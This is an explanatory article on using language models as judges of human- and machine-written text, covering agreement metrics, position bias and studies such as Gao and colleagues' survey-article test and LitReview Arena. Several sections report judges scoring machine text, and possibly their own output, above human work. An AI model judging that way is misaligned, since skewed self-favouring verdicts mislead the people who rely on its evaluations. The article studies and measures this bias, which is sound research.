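# Using language models to rate human-written and machine-written text: when they can replace human judges

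## What a language-model judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, used to score texts or choose the better of two. Researchers and companies use such judges on essays, stories, summaries and chatbot answers, which they used to pay people to rate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, call the method a default for evaluating everything from translation to dialogue. Some of the texts are written by people and others by language models. The people whose ratings the judge has to reproduce may be expert raters, with professional or specialist knowledge of the kind of text, or ordinary readers without it. Measurements of whether a judge can replace either group are easy to misread, because a judge can match people's average score exactly and still put the texts in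 the wrong order.

### Setting up a judge

Most of the work lies in the prompt, the block of instructions that goes to the model along with the text. It normally names the task, defines the criteria, fixes a scale and prescribes the form of the answer. For school essays it might run like this:

> You will read one essay by a secondary-school student. Rate only its coherence: does each paragraph follow from the last, and do they all serve one argument? Use a whole number from 1 (a pile of unconnected points) to 5 (every paragraph moves the argument on). Ignore length, spelling and whether you agree. Give two sentences of reasons that refer to particular passages, then finish with a line in the form "Score: 4".
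>
> Essay: (the full text goes here)

A short script then picks out the number. Prompts for longer work are more detailed. For stories of several thousand words, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, told the model to act as a fiction editor and described what a 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 should mean. They sent each of fourteen criteria as a separate request so that the model's rating of pacing, for example, would not influence its rating of originality. They dropped one of their three models because it gave the top score 93% of the time despite these instructions. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores cluster so close to the top of the scale that they no longer separate texts.

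The rating scale also affects how closely models agree with people. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied with the material.

The sample prompt asks for a single rating, in which the model gives one text a score. In a side-by-side comparison, the model receives two texts and names the better one or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie. Single ratings suit grading and feedback, where, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out, the user needs an absolute judgement. They also take fewer requests. Rating a hundred essays takes 100, while comparing every pair takes 4,950, or 9,900 if each pair runs in both orders. Judges often favour the text in a particular position, so it is wise to run both orders. In *Judging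 LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, and its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to count a win only when the same answer won in both positions.

Side-by-side comparison takes more requests than single ratings, but it is more sensitive to differences in quality. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether judges can tell when a chatbot makes appropriate use of a user's history, tried both formats on 403 pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Single ratings put that answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, while side-by-side comparison picked it in 89.0%. But single ratings got the order backwards in only about 1% of pairs, compared with 11% for side-by-side comparison. A judge that has to pick a winner will pick one even when the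 answers are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) documents this for two small OpenAI models. Their single ratings of paired answers differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, too little to be statistically significant, yet they kept picking winners when comparing the answers side by side, often a different one on a repeat run. Side-by-side verdicts are also more easily swayed by features that have nothing to do with quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that such features flipped about 35% of side-by-side verdicts, compared with 9% of single ratings.

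### Why researchers turned to models, and what they first found

Language models attracted researchers as judges because they cost less and work faster than people. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, paid an English teacher $140 to rate 200 stories and needed over a week to recruit raters and collect their answers. The best model they could query automatically did the job in a few hours for under $5. They also hoped that model ratings would be easier to reproduce. Human raters who repeat a task have already seen the texts, but a researcher who records the model, its settings and the random seed can in principle run the same evaluation again.

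Language-model judges have proved less repeatable than hoped. A provider can change or withdraw a model, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges gave the same text different scores on repeated runs with identical prompts and settings. Even a judge that repeats its scores can disagree with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, ran two small open models three times each on 300 short answers. The models gave identical scores on all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their correlations with the average score from nine people were 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be perfect.

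For the story experiment, Chiang and Lee took 200 writing prompts from an online forum, each with a story a person had written for it, and had GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, write another story for each prompt. Three English teachers and four language models rated all 400 stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the prompt, under the same instructions. The teachers scored the human stories higher on all four criteria. So did the two strongest models, ChatGPT and its predecessor text-davinci-003, while the two weaker models scored neither group clearly higher. The teachers had read the machine stories before the human ones, which might have shifted their standards. When three other teachers read the stories shuffled together, they still scored the human ones higher on everything except grammar.

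Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, built a more elaborate judge for news summaries. GPT-4 received the task and the definition of a criterion, wrote its own list of evaluation steps, and then filled in a form with a score. Models tend to give whole-number scores, which produces many ties, so the researchers sampled 20 answers per summary and averaged the scores. The resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method.

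The G-Eval paper also warns that a language-model judge may favor machine-written text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, that people had already compared in pairs. GPT-4 scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher on average, even where people had preferred the writer's. Among the writers' summaries, however, it gave higher scores to the ones people had preferred to GPT-3.5's. The warning was apt, though the evidence is thin because the score differences were small and the people who compared the summaries hardly agreed with one another.

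The often-cited figure of 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people comes from Zheng and colleagues and concerns chatbot answers. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. On both first answers and follow-ups, GPT-4 and a person picked the same winner 85% of the time, slightly more often than two people did (81–82%). Those percentages exclude ties and cover only about two thirds of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63–67% of the time. Random voting would give 33%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger.

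Both answers in every pair were machine-written, so we can't tell from the 80% agreement whether GPT-4 overrates machine text or whether it could rank essays written by people. Even among newer judges, success on one kind of material carries over poorly to another. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the judges on the questions from the 2023 study but 19th on a harder set, while another model rose from 16th to fifth.

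### Same scores, or same order

Plain percentage agreement flatters raters who would often agree by luck. Suppose a judge and a teacher each pass 90% of essays, without looking at them. They will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 for the passes plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the fails). Inter-rater agreement, as the term is used from here on, means how far raters give the same scores once luck has been taken out. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

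κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned scores at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the careless pair above has a kappa of 0.

Correcting for chance can lower agreement scores substantially. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59, because one category dominated the ratings. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the best models matched human ratings 79% of the time, but kappas between people and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. Applying the same formula to the chatbot figures, with random voting as the baseline, lowers GPT-4's 85% to 0.70 and its 66% to 0.49.

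Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and can count small disagreements less than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.07 among the people who compared the summaries in the G-Eval test. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, alpha between people and models was 0.35–0.42 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.49–0.60 when smaller ones counted less.

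Rank correlation measures how far two raters put texts in the same order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of texts, and subtracts the share that the raters order differently from the share that they order alike. Spearman's rho works from each text's position in the two rankings. Where there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

with d the difference between a text's two ranks and n the number of texts.

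A judge that marks every essay exactly one point below the teacher has a perfect rank correlation but never gives the same score. That is harmless when choosing a prize-winner but not when deciding who passes. Real judges can also correlate well with people without agreeing closely on scores. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those also passed the test on kappa. Ties affect correlation too. Whole-number scores gave G-Eval a higher tau (0.446) than finer weighted scores did (0.418), but a lower rho. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher tau to tied pairs, which tau had counted neither for nor against the judge.

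No fixed value of tau marks a good judge, because people also disagree with each other. Chiang and Lee found taus of 0.12 to 0.43 between text-davinci-003 and the teachers, depending on the criterion and on who or what had written the stories. Taus between individual teachers were 0.09 to 0.41. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because its scores and the teachers' were both averages of three ratings, and averaging removes noise. Even so, a model may agree poorly with experts because the task is one on which experts themselves disagree.

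Five essays are enough to show how far an average can mislead. All five are human-written, and the experts and the judge score them from 1 to 5:

| Essay | Experts' score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 |

Both columns average 3, so a comparison of averages alone would suggest that the judge is neither harsh nor lenient. But the judge orders all ten pairs of essays the opposite way from the experts, placing essay E first and essay A last, so tau is −1. The rank differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares add up to 40, so rho is 1 − 240/120, which is also −1. Kappa is less informative. The judge and experts give the same score to one essay in five, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0, as expected for a judge that scored at random. Alpha, with disagreements weighted by their squared size, is −0.8.

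### Two ways of being wrong

The judge in the table makes errors within a source, because it cannot correctly rank five texts that were all written by people. A judge can also make errors between sources, by scoring machine-written texts too high as a group. For example, a judge might give the five human essays exactly the experts' scores, but give each of five machine-written essays one point more than the experts do. If the experts' scores for the machine essays also average 3, with none above 4, this judge ranks the essays within each group perfectly. But it rates the machine essays one point higher on average than the human ones, although the experts give both groups the same average.

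A rater's source gap is their average score for machine-written texts minus their average for human-written texts. The judge's machine-text bias is its source gap minus the experts', which in the example is +1, because the judge's gap is +1 and the experts' is 0. The bias can be positive even when the judge scores human-written texts higher. In the story experiment, the teachers' average likability scores were 3.78 for the human stories and 2.59 for the GPT-2 stories, a source gap of −1.19. The averages from text-davinci-003, the judge, were 3.99 and 3.84, a gap of −0.15. Both rated the human stories higher, but relative to the teachers, the model was biased toward the machine stories by about one point. Some of that bias arises because the model used only a narrow part of the scale. But even relative to the spread of each rater's own scores, the teachers' gap was well over twice the model's.

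Pooling human and machine texts can hide a judge's inability to rank texts from the same source. For example, a sample might contain five human texts that are all better than its five machine texts. A judge that recognises this but orders the texts within each group at random gets all 25 mixed pairs right and about half of the other 20. Its expected tau over all ten texts is 25/45, or 0.56, which is higher than any text-davinci-003 achieved with the teachers, even though the judge cannot tell a good human text from a bad one. Chiang and Lee avoided this problem by computing tau separately for each source.

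Neither test can replace the other. Similarly, for judges that compare chatbots, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an evaluation of 48 judge set-ups in which how well a judge did on single verdicts could differ from how well it ranked whole systems. A judge can also make both errors, as GPT-4 did when it scored survey articles in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia-Style Survey Generation* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Which error matters depends on the task. A teacher who is sure that students wrote every essay needs a judge that puts those essays in the right order, and its generosity to machine text won't affect the result. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model writes as well as journalists do needs a judge that gets the averages of the two groups right, even if it ranks individual journalists poorly.

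## The study in which GPT-4 scored disliked human articles above liked ones

Gao and colleagues mainly studied whether language models could write short encyclopaedia-style articles about natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Their comparison of GPT-4's scores with experts' preferences takes up one paragraph and one bar chart. GPT-4 gave its own articles higher scores than human-written ones. Among the human-written articles, it scored the group that experts had disliked above the group they had liked. A larger 2026 study found something like the first result with a newer judge. The second result may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

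### The articles and the experts

The human articles come from *Surfer100*, a collection written by eight annotators (Li, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021). For each of 100 topics, an annotator searched Google, read the pages listed in the first two screens of results, and paraphrased the useful parts under five headings: introduction, history, key ideas, variations and applications. Each section had to be 50–150 words long, and an article took 45 to 60 minutes. The results are digests of web pages, some way short of what a specialist could write with more time. For example, Gao and colleagues note that the article on multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages at once, explains that the languages share a vocabulary but omits the main idea, which is that words with similar meanings get similar internal representations whatever their language.

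GPT-4 wrote articles on 99 of the topics. Its prompt included instructions for each section and used the hundredth human article, on a technique called Word2Vec, as an example. GPT-4 had no web access in this part of the study, so it relied on what it had learned in training.

To find raters, the researchers had four specialists score articles by GPT models on 20 topics. The four disagreed widely, and the researchers kept the two whose scores were closest. Choosing raters because they agree makes experts seem to agree more than they do. It may also have selected the more generous pair. The four specialists gave GPT-4's articles an average of 4.60 out of 5 for readability and 4.35 for relevance, while the chosen two gave 4.95 and 4.88. Part of that difference could come from the topics, since the four rated only 20 and the two went on to rate all 99.

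The two experts and GPT-4 scored GPT-4's articles from 1 to 5 on six criteria, but the experts did not score the human articles this way. Instead, two experts compared the human and GPT-4 articles on each topic, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they found more likeable or called them equal. Gao and colleagues do not say whether these were the same two people. The experts' verdicts had a kappa of 0.68, which is good agreement for a question of taste. When the experts differed, the researchers picked one of the two verdicts at random. If chance agreement lay between a third and a half, as is likely with three possible verdicts, a kappa of 0.68 means that the experts differed on 16 to 21 of the 99 topics. These random labels blur the difference between liked and disliked articles. They would not systematically reverse it, but they could by chance push a small difference in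 either direction.

The researchers then sorted the articles into liked, disliked and equal groups and averaged GPT-4's scores within each. The scores covered readability, relevance, redundancy (high means little repetition) and hallucination (high means little invented material). The researchers left out completeness and factuality because, they argued, nobody could judge these blind.

### Higher scores for its own articles

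GPT-4's articles scored high throughout, and the human articles scored slightly lower in all three groups. Gao and colleagues interpret this as bias, consistent with the warning in the G-Eval paper a few months earlier.

Higher scores for machine-written text are not a bias if the machine-written text is better. Nobody can calculate the machine-text bias here, because the experts never scored the human articles. The paper also doesn't report how many comparisons each side won. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-4's articles as more up to date and accessible than the human ones. If the experts preferred GPT-4's articles on most topics, GPT-4 was right to score them higher on average.

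GPT-4 scored human articles below its own versions even in the liked group, where experts had preferred the human ones. This is the better evidence for bias, but the experts chose the more likeable article while GPT-4 scored four other qualities, so the two could differ without either being wrong.

Even if the bias is real, the study cannot show whether GPT-4 favours machine-written text in general or only its own, because every machine-written article in this comparison came from GPT-4. The researchers already had articles on the same 99 topics by Meta's Llama 2, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 had scored those too, and experts had compared them with the human articles, the results could have separated a bias towards its own text from a wider bias towards machine-written text.

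### Did GPT-4 really prefer the worse human articles?

Gao and colleagues conclude cautiously from the reversal that GPT-4 may not yet be a perfect substitute for people when it assesses human-written text. A human article counted as disliked if it lost to GPT-4's article on the same topic, and the experts never compared two human articles with each other. The disliked articles were therefore not necessarily worse than the liked ones, so the reversal doesn't show that GPT-4 prefers bad human writing to good.

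Suppose that on one topic the human article deserves a 4 and GPT-4's article a 5, while on another the human article deserves a 3 and GPT-4's a 2. The experts will dislike the first human article and like the second. A perfect judge would still score the disliked article above the liked one, as GPT-4 did.

For this to happen across a whole collection, GPT-4's articles must vary more from topic to topic than the human ones, and the two must tend to be good on the same topics. If the quality of both follows a normal distribution, the disliked human articles are better on average than the liked ones whenever

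r × σ_m > σ_h

where σ_m and σ_h are the standard deviations of the quality of the machine and human articles, and r is the correlation between them. If GPT-4's quality varies twice as much as the annotators', any correlation above 0.5 is enough. If the two are unrelated, a human article that loses is on average a weaker one, and the reversal does count against GPT-4.

The first situation is plausible because GPT-4 was writing from memory and so probably did much better on famous techniques than on obscure ones. The annotators could look up either kind, though they too would have found better pages to paraphrase on the famous ones. Testing whether this explains the reversal would require separate quality ratings of the human articles, which the study lacks.

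The G-Eval researchers grouped freelance writers' news summaries in the same way and got the opposite result. Both results can be true, because the texts were so different, but GPT-4 clearly does not score disliked human writing above liked human writing in every case.

The reversal may also be noise. Gao and colleagues report no significance test for it and don't give the size of the groups. They show the group averages only as bars on an axis from 3.5 to 5, with no values printed. On the four criteria, GPT-4's scores for its own articles had standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.50. If its scores for human articles varied about as much, and each group had 30 articles, I roughly estimate that the averages would have to differ by between 0.1 and 0.2 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The exact threshold depends on how closely the four criteria move together, and it would be higher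 with fewer than 30 articles in either group.

A few articles can produce a difference of that size when most scores are near the maximum. GPT-4 gave its own articles average scores of 4.67 to 4.86 out of 5 on the four criteria, and its averages for human articles were only slightly lower. In a group of 30, four articles that each lose three points on a single criterion lower the overall average by 0.1. Because of this ceiling effect, the reversal could reflect how GPT-4 scored a handful of flawed articles and be weak evidence of how it ranked the rest.

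GPT-4 was also judging something different from the experts. Its four criteria mostly penalise faults such as bad grammar, digressions, repetition and false statements, but an expert can like an article with some of these faults because it explains a hard idea well. The instructions on redundancy may have added to the disagreement. They called for a low score for sections longer than 150 tokens, the pieces of text that models process, but the human writers had a limit of 150 words, which is about 200 tokens. If GPT-4 applied the rule literally, it would have marked down a full-length section that an expert might have liked for its extra detail.

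In a fair test, experts and GPT-4 would each score the human articles for likeability, one at a time, and the researchers would compute a rank correlation between the two sets of scores over those articles alone. With 99 articles and two experts, this would have taken little more work than the comparisons they ran.

### "Strong consistency" with experts

Elsewhere in the paper Gao and colleagues report "strong consistency" between GPT-4's ratings and human judgement. The evidence comes entirely from GPT-4's own articles:

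| Criterion | Experts' average | GPT-4's average | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.95 | 4.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Relevance | 4.88 | 4.67 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Redundancy | 4.77 | 4.85 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Hallucination | 4.84 | 4.86 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Completeness | 4.29 | 3.93 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Factuality | 4.80 | 4.56 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The averages are close, but the rank correlations are weak. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.24 would mean that GPT-4 and the experts put 62% of pairs of articles in the same order, and a tau of 0.07 would mean 53.5%. Guessing would give 50%. The p-value is the probability of getting a tau at least as far from zero as the observed one if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Only factuality has a p-value clearly below the usual threshold of 0.05.

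The experts' scores barely differed, so GPT-4 had little ranking to match. They gave the same readability score to 96 of the 99 articles, and because the average was 4.95, nearly all of those scores must have been 5s. When almost every article ties for first place, even a good judge can get a low tau. So the table neither supports the claim of strong consistency nor shows that GPT-4 was a poor judge of these articles.

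GPT-4's inconsistency with itself is more worrying. The researchers ran it in separate sessions and computed Krippendorff's alpha between the results. Alpha was 0.45 for factuality and 0.32 for completeness, but 0.09 for readability and 0.003 for redundancy. Alpha among the experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.59. The sessions agreed on redundancy no more than chance would predict, although 73% of the scores were identical. One session's redundancy scores are therefore almost no evidence of which articles were more repetitive, and redundancy was one of the four criteria behind the reversal.

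Gao and colleagues also write that human experts remain indispensable for fact-checking. This is plausible, given that GPT-4 wrongly credited Google with inventing the knowledge graph, but they ran no experiment in which people and GPT-4 looked for the same errors. Their closest evidence is the factuality scores, which are weak evidence against the claim, because GPT-4 came nearest to the experts' ranking on factuality and scored its own articles more strictly than the experts did.

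### Newer models and longer reviews

GPT-4 is an old model, and the Surfer100 articles are only a few hundred words long. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger comparison on literature reviews, which survey the research on a topic for other researchers. They took topics from a pool of more than 3,000 survey papers on AI, each with over 50 citations, and asked nine AI systems to write reviews on them. Four were agents, which plan, search and write in several steps, and five were language models working alone.

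The raters were 105 people with experience of writing AI papers. The organisers used a questionnaire about their research and publications to match each person to topics they knew. For each judgement, a rater saw two anonymous drafts in random order and answered five questions: which draft covered the literature better, supported its claims better, had the better structure, made better suggestions for research, and would be more useful overall as a starting point. For each question, raters could choose either draft, call a tie or reject both, and they had to give written reasons. They could look up the cited papers, and the organisers warned them against rewarding smooth prose or long reference lists. The study collected about 3,000 judgements, each with answers to all five questions.

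These experts clearly preferred human writing. They picked a winner on overall usefulness in 904 comparisons between a human draft and an AI draft, and the AI draft won 208 of them (23.0%). The abstract attributes this rate to "even the strongest current systems", but the rate combines results from all nine systems, some of which were much weaker than others. In a smaller biology trial, experts again rated the human drafts above the AI drafts.

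Two things make the human lead harder to interpret. First, Zhao and colleagues do not say where the human drafts came from. If they were based on published surveys, the experts might have recognised some of them, and the AI drafts were being compared with work that had already been edited and peer reviewed. Second, the experts may have relied on features that are easy to count, such as citations. LitReview Arena belongs to a wider platform for comparing scientific texts, and according to *OmniScientist* (2025), the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes about literature reviews there, especially when one text had many more than the other. The warning about reference lists should have reduced this effect, but no one has measured by how much.

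### From ratings to win rates

Zhao and colleagues report their results as Elo ratings, a system first used to rank chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If A has a rating of R_A and B a rating of R_B, A's expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Chess ratings change after each game, but with a fixed set of results, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best fit them all at once. Zhao and colleagues did this with the experts' votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side and treating all human drafts as a single contestant.

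The human drafts scored 1668.8 on overall usefulness and the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 1449.1, a difference of 219.7 points that corresponds to an expected win rate of 78% for the human draft. Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to judge 500 of the comparisons and calculated a second set of ratings from its verdicts. These ratings reversed the order, with GPT-5.2 at 2490 and the human drafts at 310. The difference of 2,180 points implies that the human draft would win about one comparison in 280,000. A sample of 500 is too small to establish such odds, so in practice the figure means that the judge almost never preferred a human draft to one from a strong AI system.

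| Question | Experts' ratings: human, GPT-5.2 | Expected human wins, from experts' ratings | Judge's ratings: human, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 1787.4, 1632.8 | 71% | 378, 2439 |
| Claim support | 1565.6, 1536.5 | 54% | 321, 2470 |
| Structure | 1502.5, 1322.4 | 74% | 317, 2485 |
| Research suggestions | 1521.5, 1272.7 | 81% | 407, 2367 |
| Overall usefulness | 1668.8, 1449.1 | 78% | 310, 2490 |

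The experts' preference for human drafts varied by question. They saw little difference between the human and GPT-5.2 drafts in how well claims were supported, but they rated the human drafts' research suggestions much higher. The judge's ratings hardly differed across the five questions, so whatever made it prefer GPT-5.2 seems to have affected all its answers.

The 78% is only an estimate. The same formula predicts that human drafts would have won about 95% of comparisons if they had met all nine AI systems equally often, but they won 77%. Either they met GPT-5.2 far more often than the others, or the ratings exaggerate the human drafts' lead. The lead is also smaller against Open Deep Research, the better of two systems built for research or survey writing that Zhao and colleagues tested on a subset of the topics. The ratings there give the human draft an expected win rate of 61% against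 it.

### What one judge can show

The judge was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its short prompt contained the five questions but no examples of expert verdicts, and it judged each comparison once. Qwen placed the human drafts eighth out of ten, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

With the human drafts removed, Qwen3's ranking of the AI systems on overall usefulness differs from the experts' only in two swaps between neighbours, and Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.97. With the human drafts included, rho between the published rankings falls to 0.64. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, perhaps because they calculated it from the experts' votes on the 500 sampled comparisons alone.) Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from the placing of the human drafts. A developer could have relied on Qwen3 to choose between the AI systems, but would have got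 the wrong answer by using it to find out whether those systems had caught up with people.

In both swaps, a Qwen system moved up one place. Qwen Deep Research passed Claude Opus 4.5, and Qwen3-235B, which was also the judge, passed OpenAI Deep Research. This is consistent with self-preference, but two places are too few to establish it. Self-preference could not explain the main error, because an OpenAI system gained the most from the judge's verdicts.

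The judge did much worse on individual comparisons than its ranking of AI systems suggests. It agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time on overall usefulness, counting half a point whenever the experts called a tie or rejected both drafts. Experts agreed with one another 86.1% of the time, so disagreement among them does not explain the judge's low score. It might explain the judge's score on research suggestions, which Zhao and colleagues name as one of its blind spots. Experts agreed with one another only 55.6% of the time there, while the judge agreed with them 62.0% of the time.

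A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave the same verdict as Qwen3 on overall usefulness 74.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that language models share a preference for surface polish. The agreement suggests that Qwen3's verdicts were not just random, but two judges can agree that often mainly because they rank the AI systems similarly. Separate DeepSeek ratings that include the human drafts would show whether it has the same bias.

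Some newer or stronger judges did better without any correction. On overall usefulness, rho with the experts' ranking was 0.770 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhao and colleagues do not report these models' rankings, but the correlations limit how low they can have ranked the human drafts, which the experts put first. If a judge moves the top contestant out of ten down to eighth place, rho can be no higher than 0.66, even if the other nine are in the right order. Assuming the two models ranked the same ten contestants, a rho of 0.77 or 0.81 means that they put the human drafts sixth or higher. They may have had no bias against the human drafts or a substantial one, since sixth place would put five AI systems ahead of them. Qwen3 itself came much closer to the experts once Zhao and colleagues added expert verdicts to its prompt.

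Claims that AI systems now write better surveys than people therefore depend heavily on who judged the surveys. In *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025), side-by-side comparisons ranked surveys by an AI system called IterSurvey above human-written ones on 60% of topics. That result would suggest that the system had caught up with human authors if it came from expert raters, but a judge with Qwen3's bias could produce it even if experts preferred the human survey nearly every time.

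LitReview Arena cannot be used to check the reversal that Gao and colleagues reported, because it treats all human drafts as one contestant. Its ratings compare human writing as a whole with each AI system, so they do not show whether the judge can tell a good human review from a poor one.

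## Choosing the people whose judgement the model should match

An LLM judge is right or wrong relative to some group of people. Qwen3, for example, was wrong about the human-written literature reviews only in the sense that 105 researchers disagreed with it. Experts and ordinary readers often disagree about machine-written text, so the same judge can look badly biased or nearly sound depending on whom its developer hired as raters. The developer has to choose the raters before measuring anything, and the choice depends on what the ratings are for.

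### One judge, two biases

In the clearest example, from Ismayilzada and colleagues (2024), 60 people and 60 language models wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Experts, non-experts and LLM judges then rated the stories on a five-point scale. On average, the experts scored the human stories 1.25 points higher than the machine stories. The non-experts favoured the machine stories by 1.19 points, and the LLM judges favoured them by 1.85.

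| Raters the judges should match | Raters' source gap | Judges' source gap | Machine-text bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −1.25 | +1.85 | 3.10 |
| Non-experts | +1.19 | +1.85 | 0.66 |

A bias of 3.10 points is more than three quarters of the scale's range. A developer who had hired only non-experts would have found a bias of 0.66 and might have thought it small enough to correct. Experts and non-experts differed by 2.44 points, nearly four times the gap between the model judges and the non-experts. Models also agreed better with non-experts than with experts in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of datasets with human ratings.

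Measurements of the stories partly support the experts. The machine stories used more complex language, but they were less novel, less surprising and less varied than those of the average human writer. Complex language may be what impressed the non-experts and the models, though the ratings alone aren't enough to establish that.

Financial writing divides people in a similar way. Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Turing Test*, recruited eight finance students and five professionals with more than five years in the industry, three of whom had more than ten. The raters read analyses of earnings calls, the meetings at which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts. Some were analysts' reports from the Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data service, and GPT-4 had written the others from transcripts of the calls. The raters scored four qualities from 1 to 5. These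 are the source gaps for the analyses that GPT-4 wrote in the role of a professional analyst:

| Quality | Students | All five professionals | Three most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | +0.52 | −0.13 | −0.35 |
| Convincingness | +0.91 | −0.68 | −1.15 |
| Logic | +0.72 | −0.57 | −1.06 |
| Usefulness | +0.63 | −0.81 | −1.51 |

The students preferred GPT-4's analyses on every quality, and the professionals preferred the analysts' reports. The students had studied finance, so some training in a subject is evidently not enough to make a rater judge as a practitioner does. The raters' behaviour matched their scores when they forecast whether the company's share price would rise or fall, first from a neutral summary and then after reading an analysis. The students changed their forecasts more often after reading GPT-4's analysis (31.3% of cases) than after reading an analyst's (25.0%).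 The professionals changed theirs less often after reading GPT-4's (24.7%) than after reading an analyst's (28.3%).

Experts don't always prefer human writing, however. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked trained writers and language models to imitate well-known authors. Trained writers and ordinary readers then compared the passages without knowing their source. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. When the researchers first fine-tuned a model by training it further on an author's books, both groups preferred the machine's passages. Expert ratings of one model's writing are therefore a poor guide to how experts will rate the next model, or the same model after more training.

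### What ordinary readers prefer

Some raters are experts in language models but not in the kinds of text they are rating. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) used ten such raters, all students or researchers in language technology. They read texts in Chinese, Russian or Arabic, including news, student essays, summaries and tweets. They chose between a human-written text and two machine-written ones, or rejected all three. They picked the human text about half the time.

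Wang and colleagues call this an even split between human and machine, but raters chose among one human text and two machine texts, so random choice would have picked the human text only a third of the time. The same imbalance weakens their finding that, where raters had trouble telling the sources apart, they preferred a machine text in at least two thirds of cases. Random choice would produce roughly that share.

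The raters generally preferred human text when they could recognise it. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias towards fellow humans, but another possible explanation is that machine text is easiest to recognise where it is worst. Raters spotted the machine-written Chinese essays almost every time, and found them wordy, shallow and badly connected. The quality of the human text matters too. Three of four raters preferred the machine's answers to emotional questions from the Chinese website Zhihu, and their comments suggest that this was partly because some of the site's users had written spiteful replies.

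Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested a much larger group of ordinary readers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each participant that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes deliberately naming the wrong one. Participants rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Ratings rose by a further 3% when participants believed the author was human.

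This label effect has turned up many times. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments on it with 27,491 participants. The effect is large enough to distort the ratings that a judge has to match. If labelling a story as human-written raises its rating by 3%, whether a person or a machine wrote it, truthful labels would have cut ChatGPT's lead in quality from 6% to about 3%. Human raters should therefore not know who wrote a text, unless the aim is to predict how readers will react to a labelled one. Language models also respond to such labels, according to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025).

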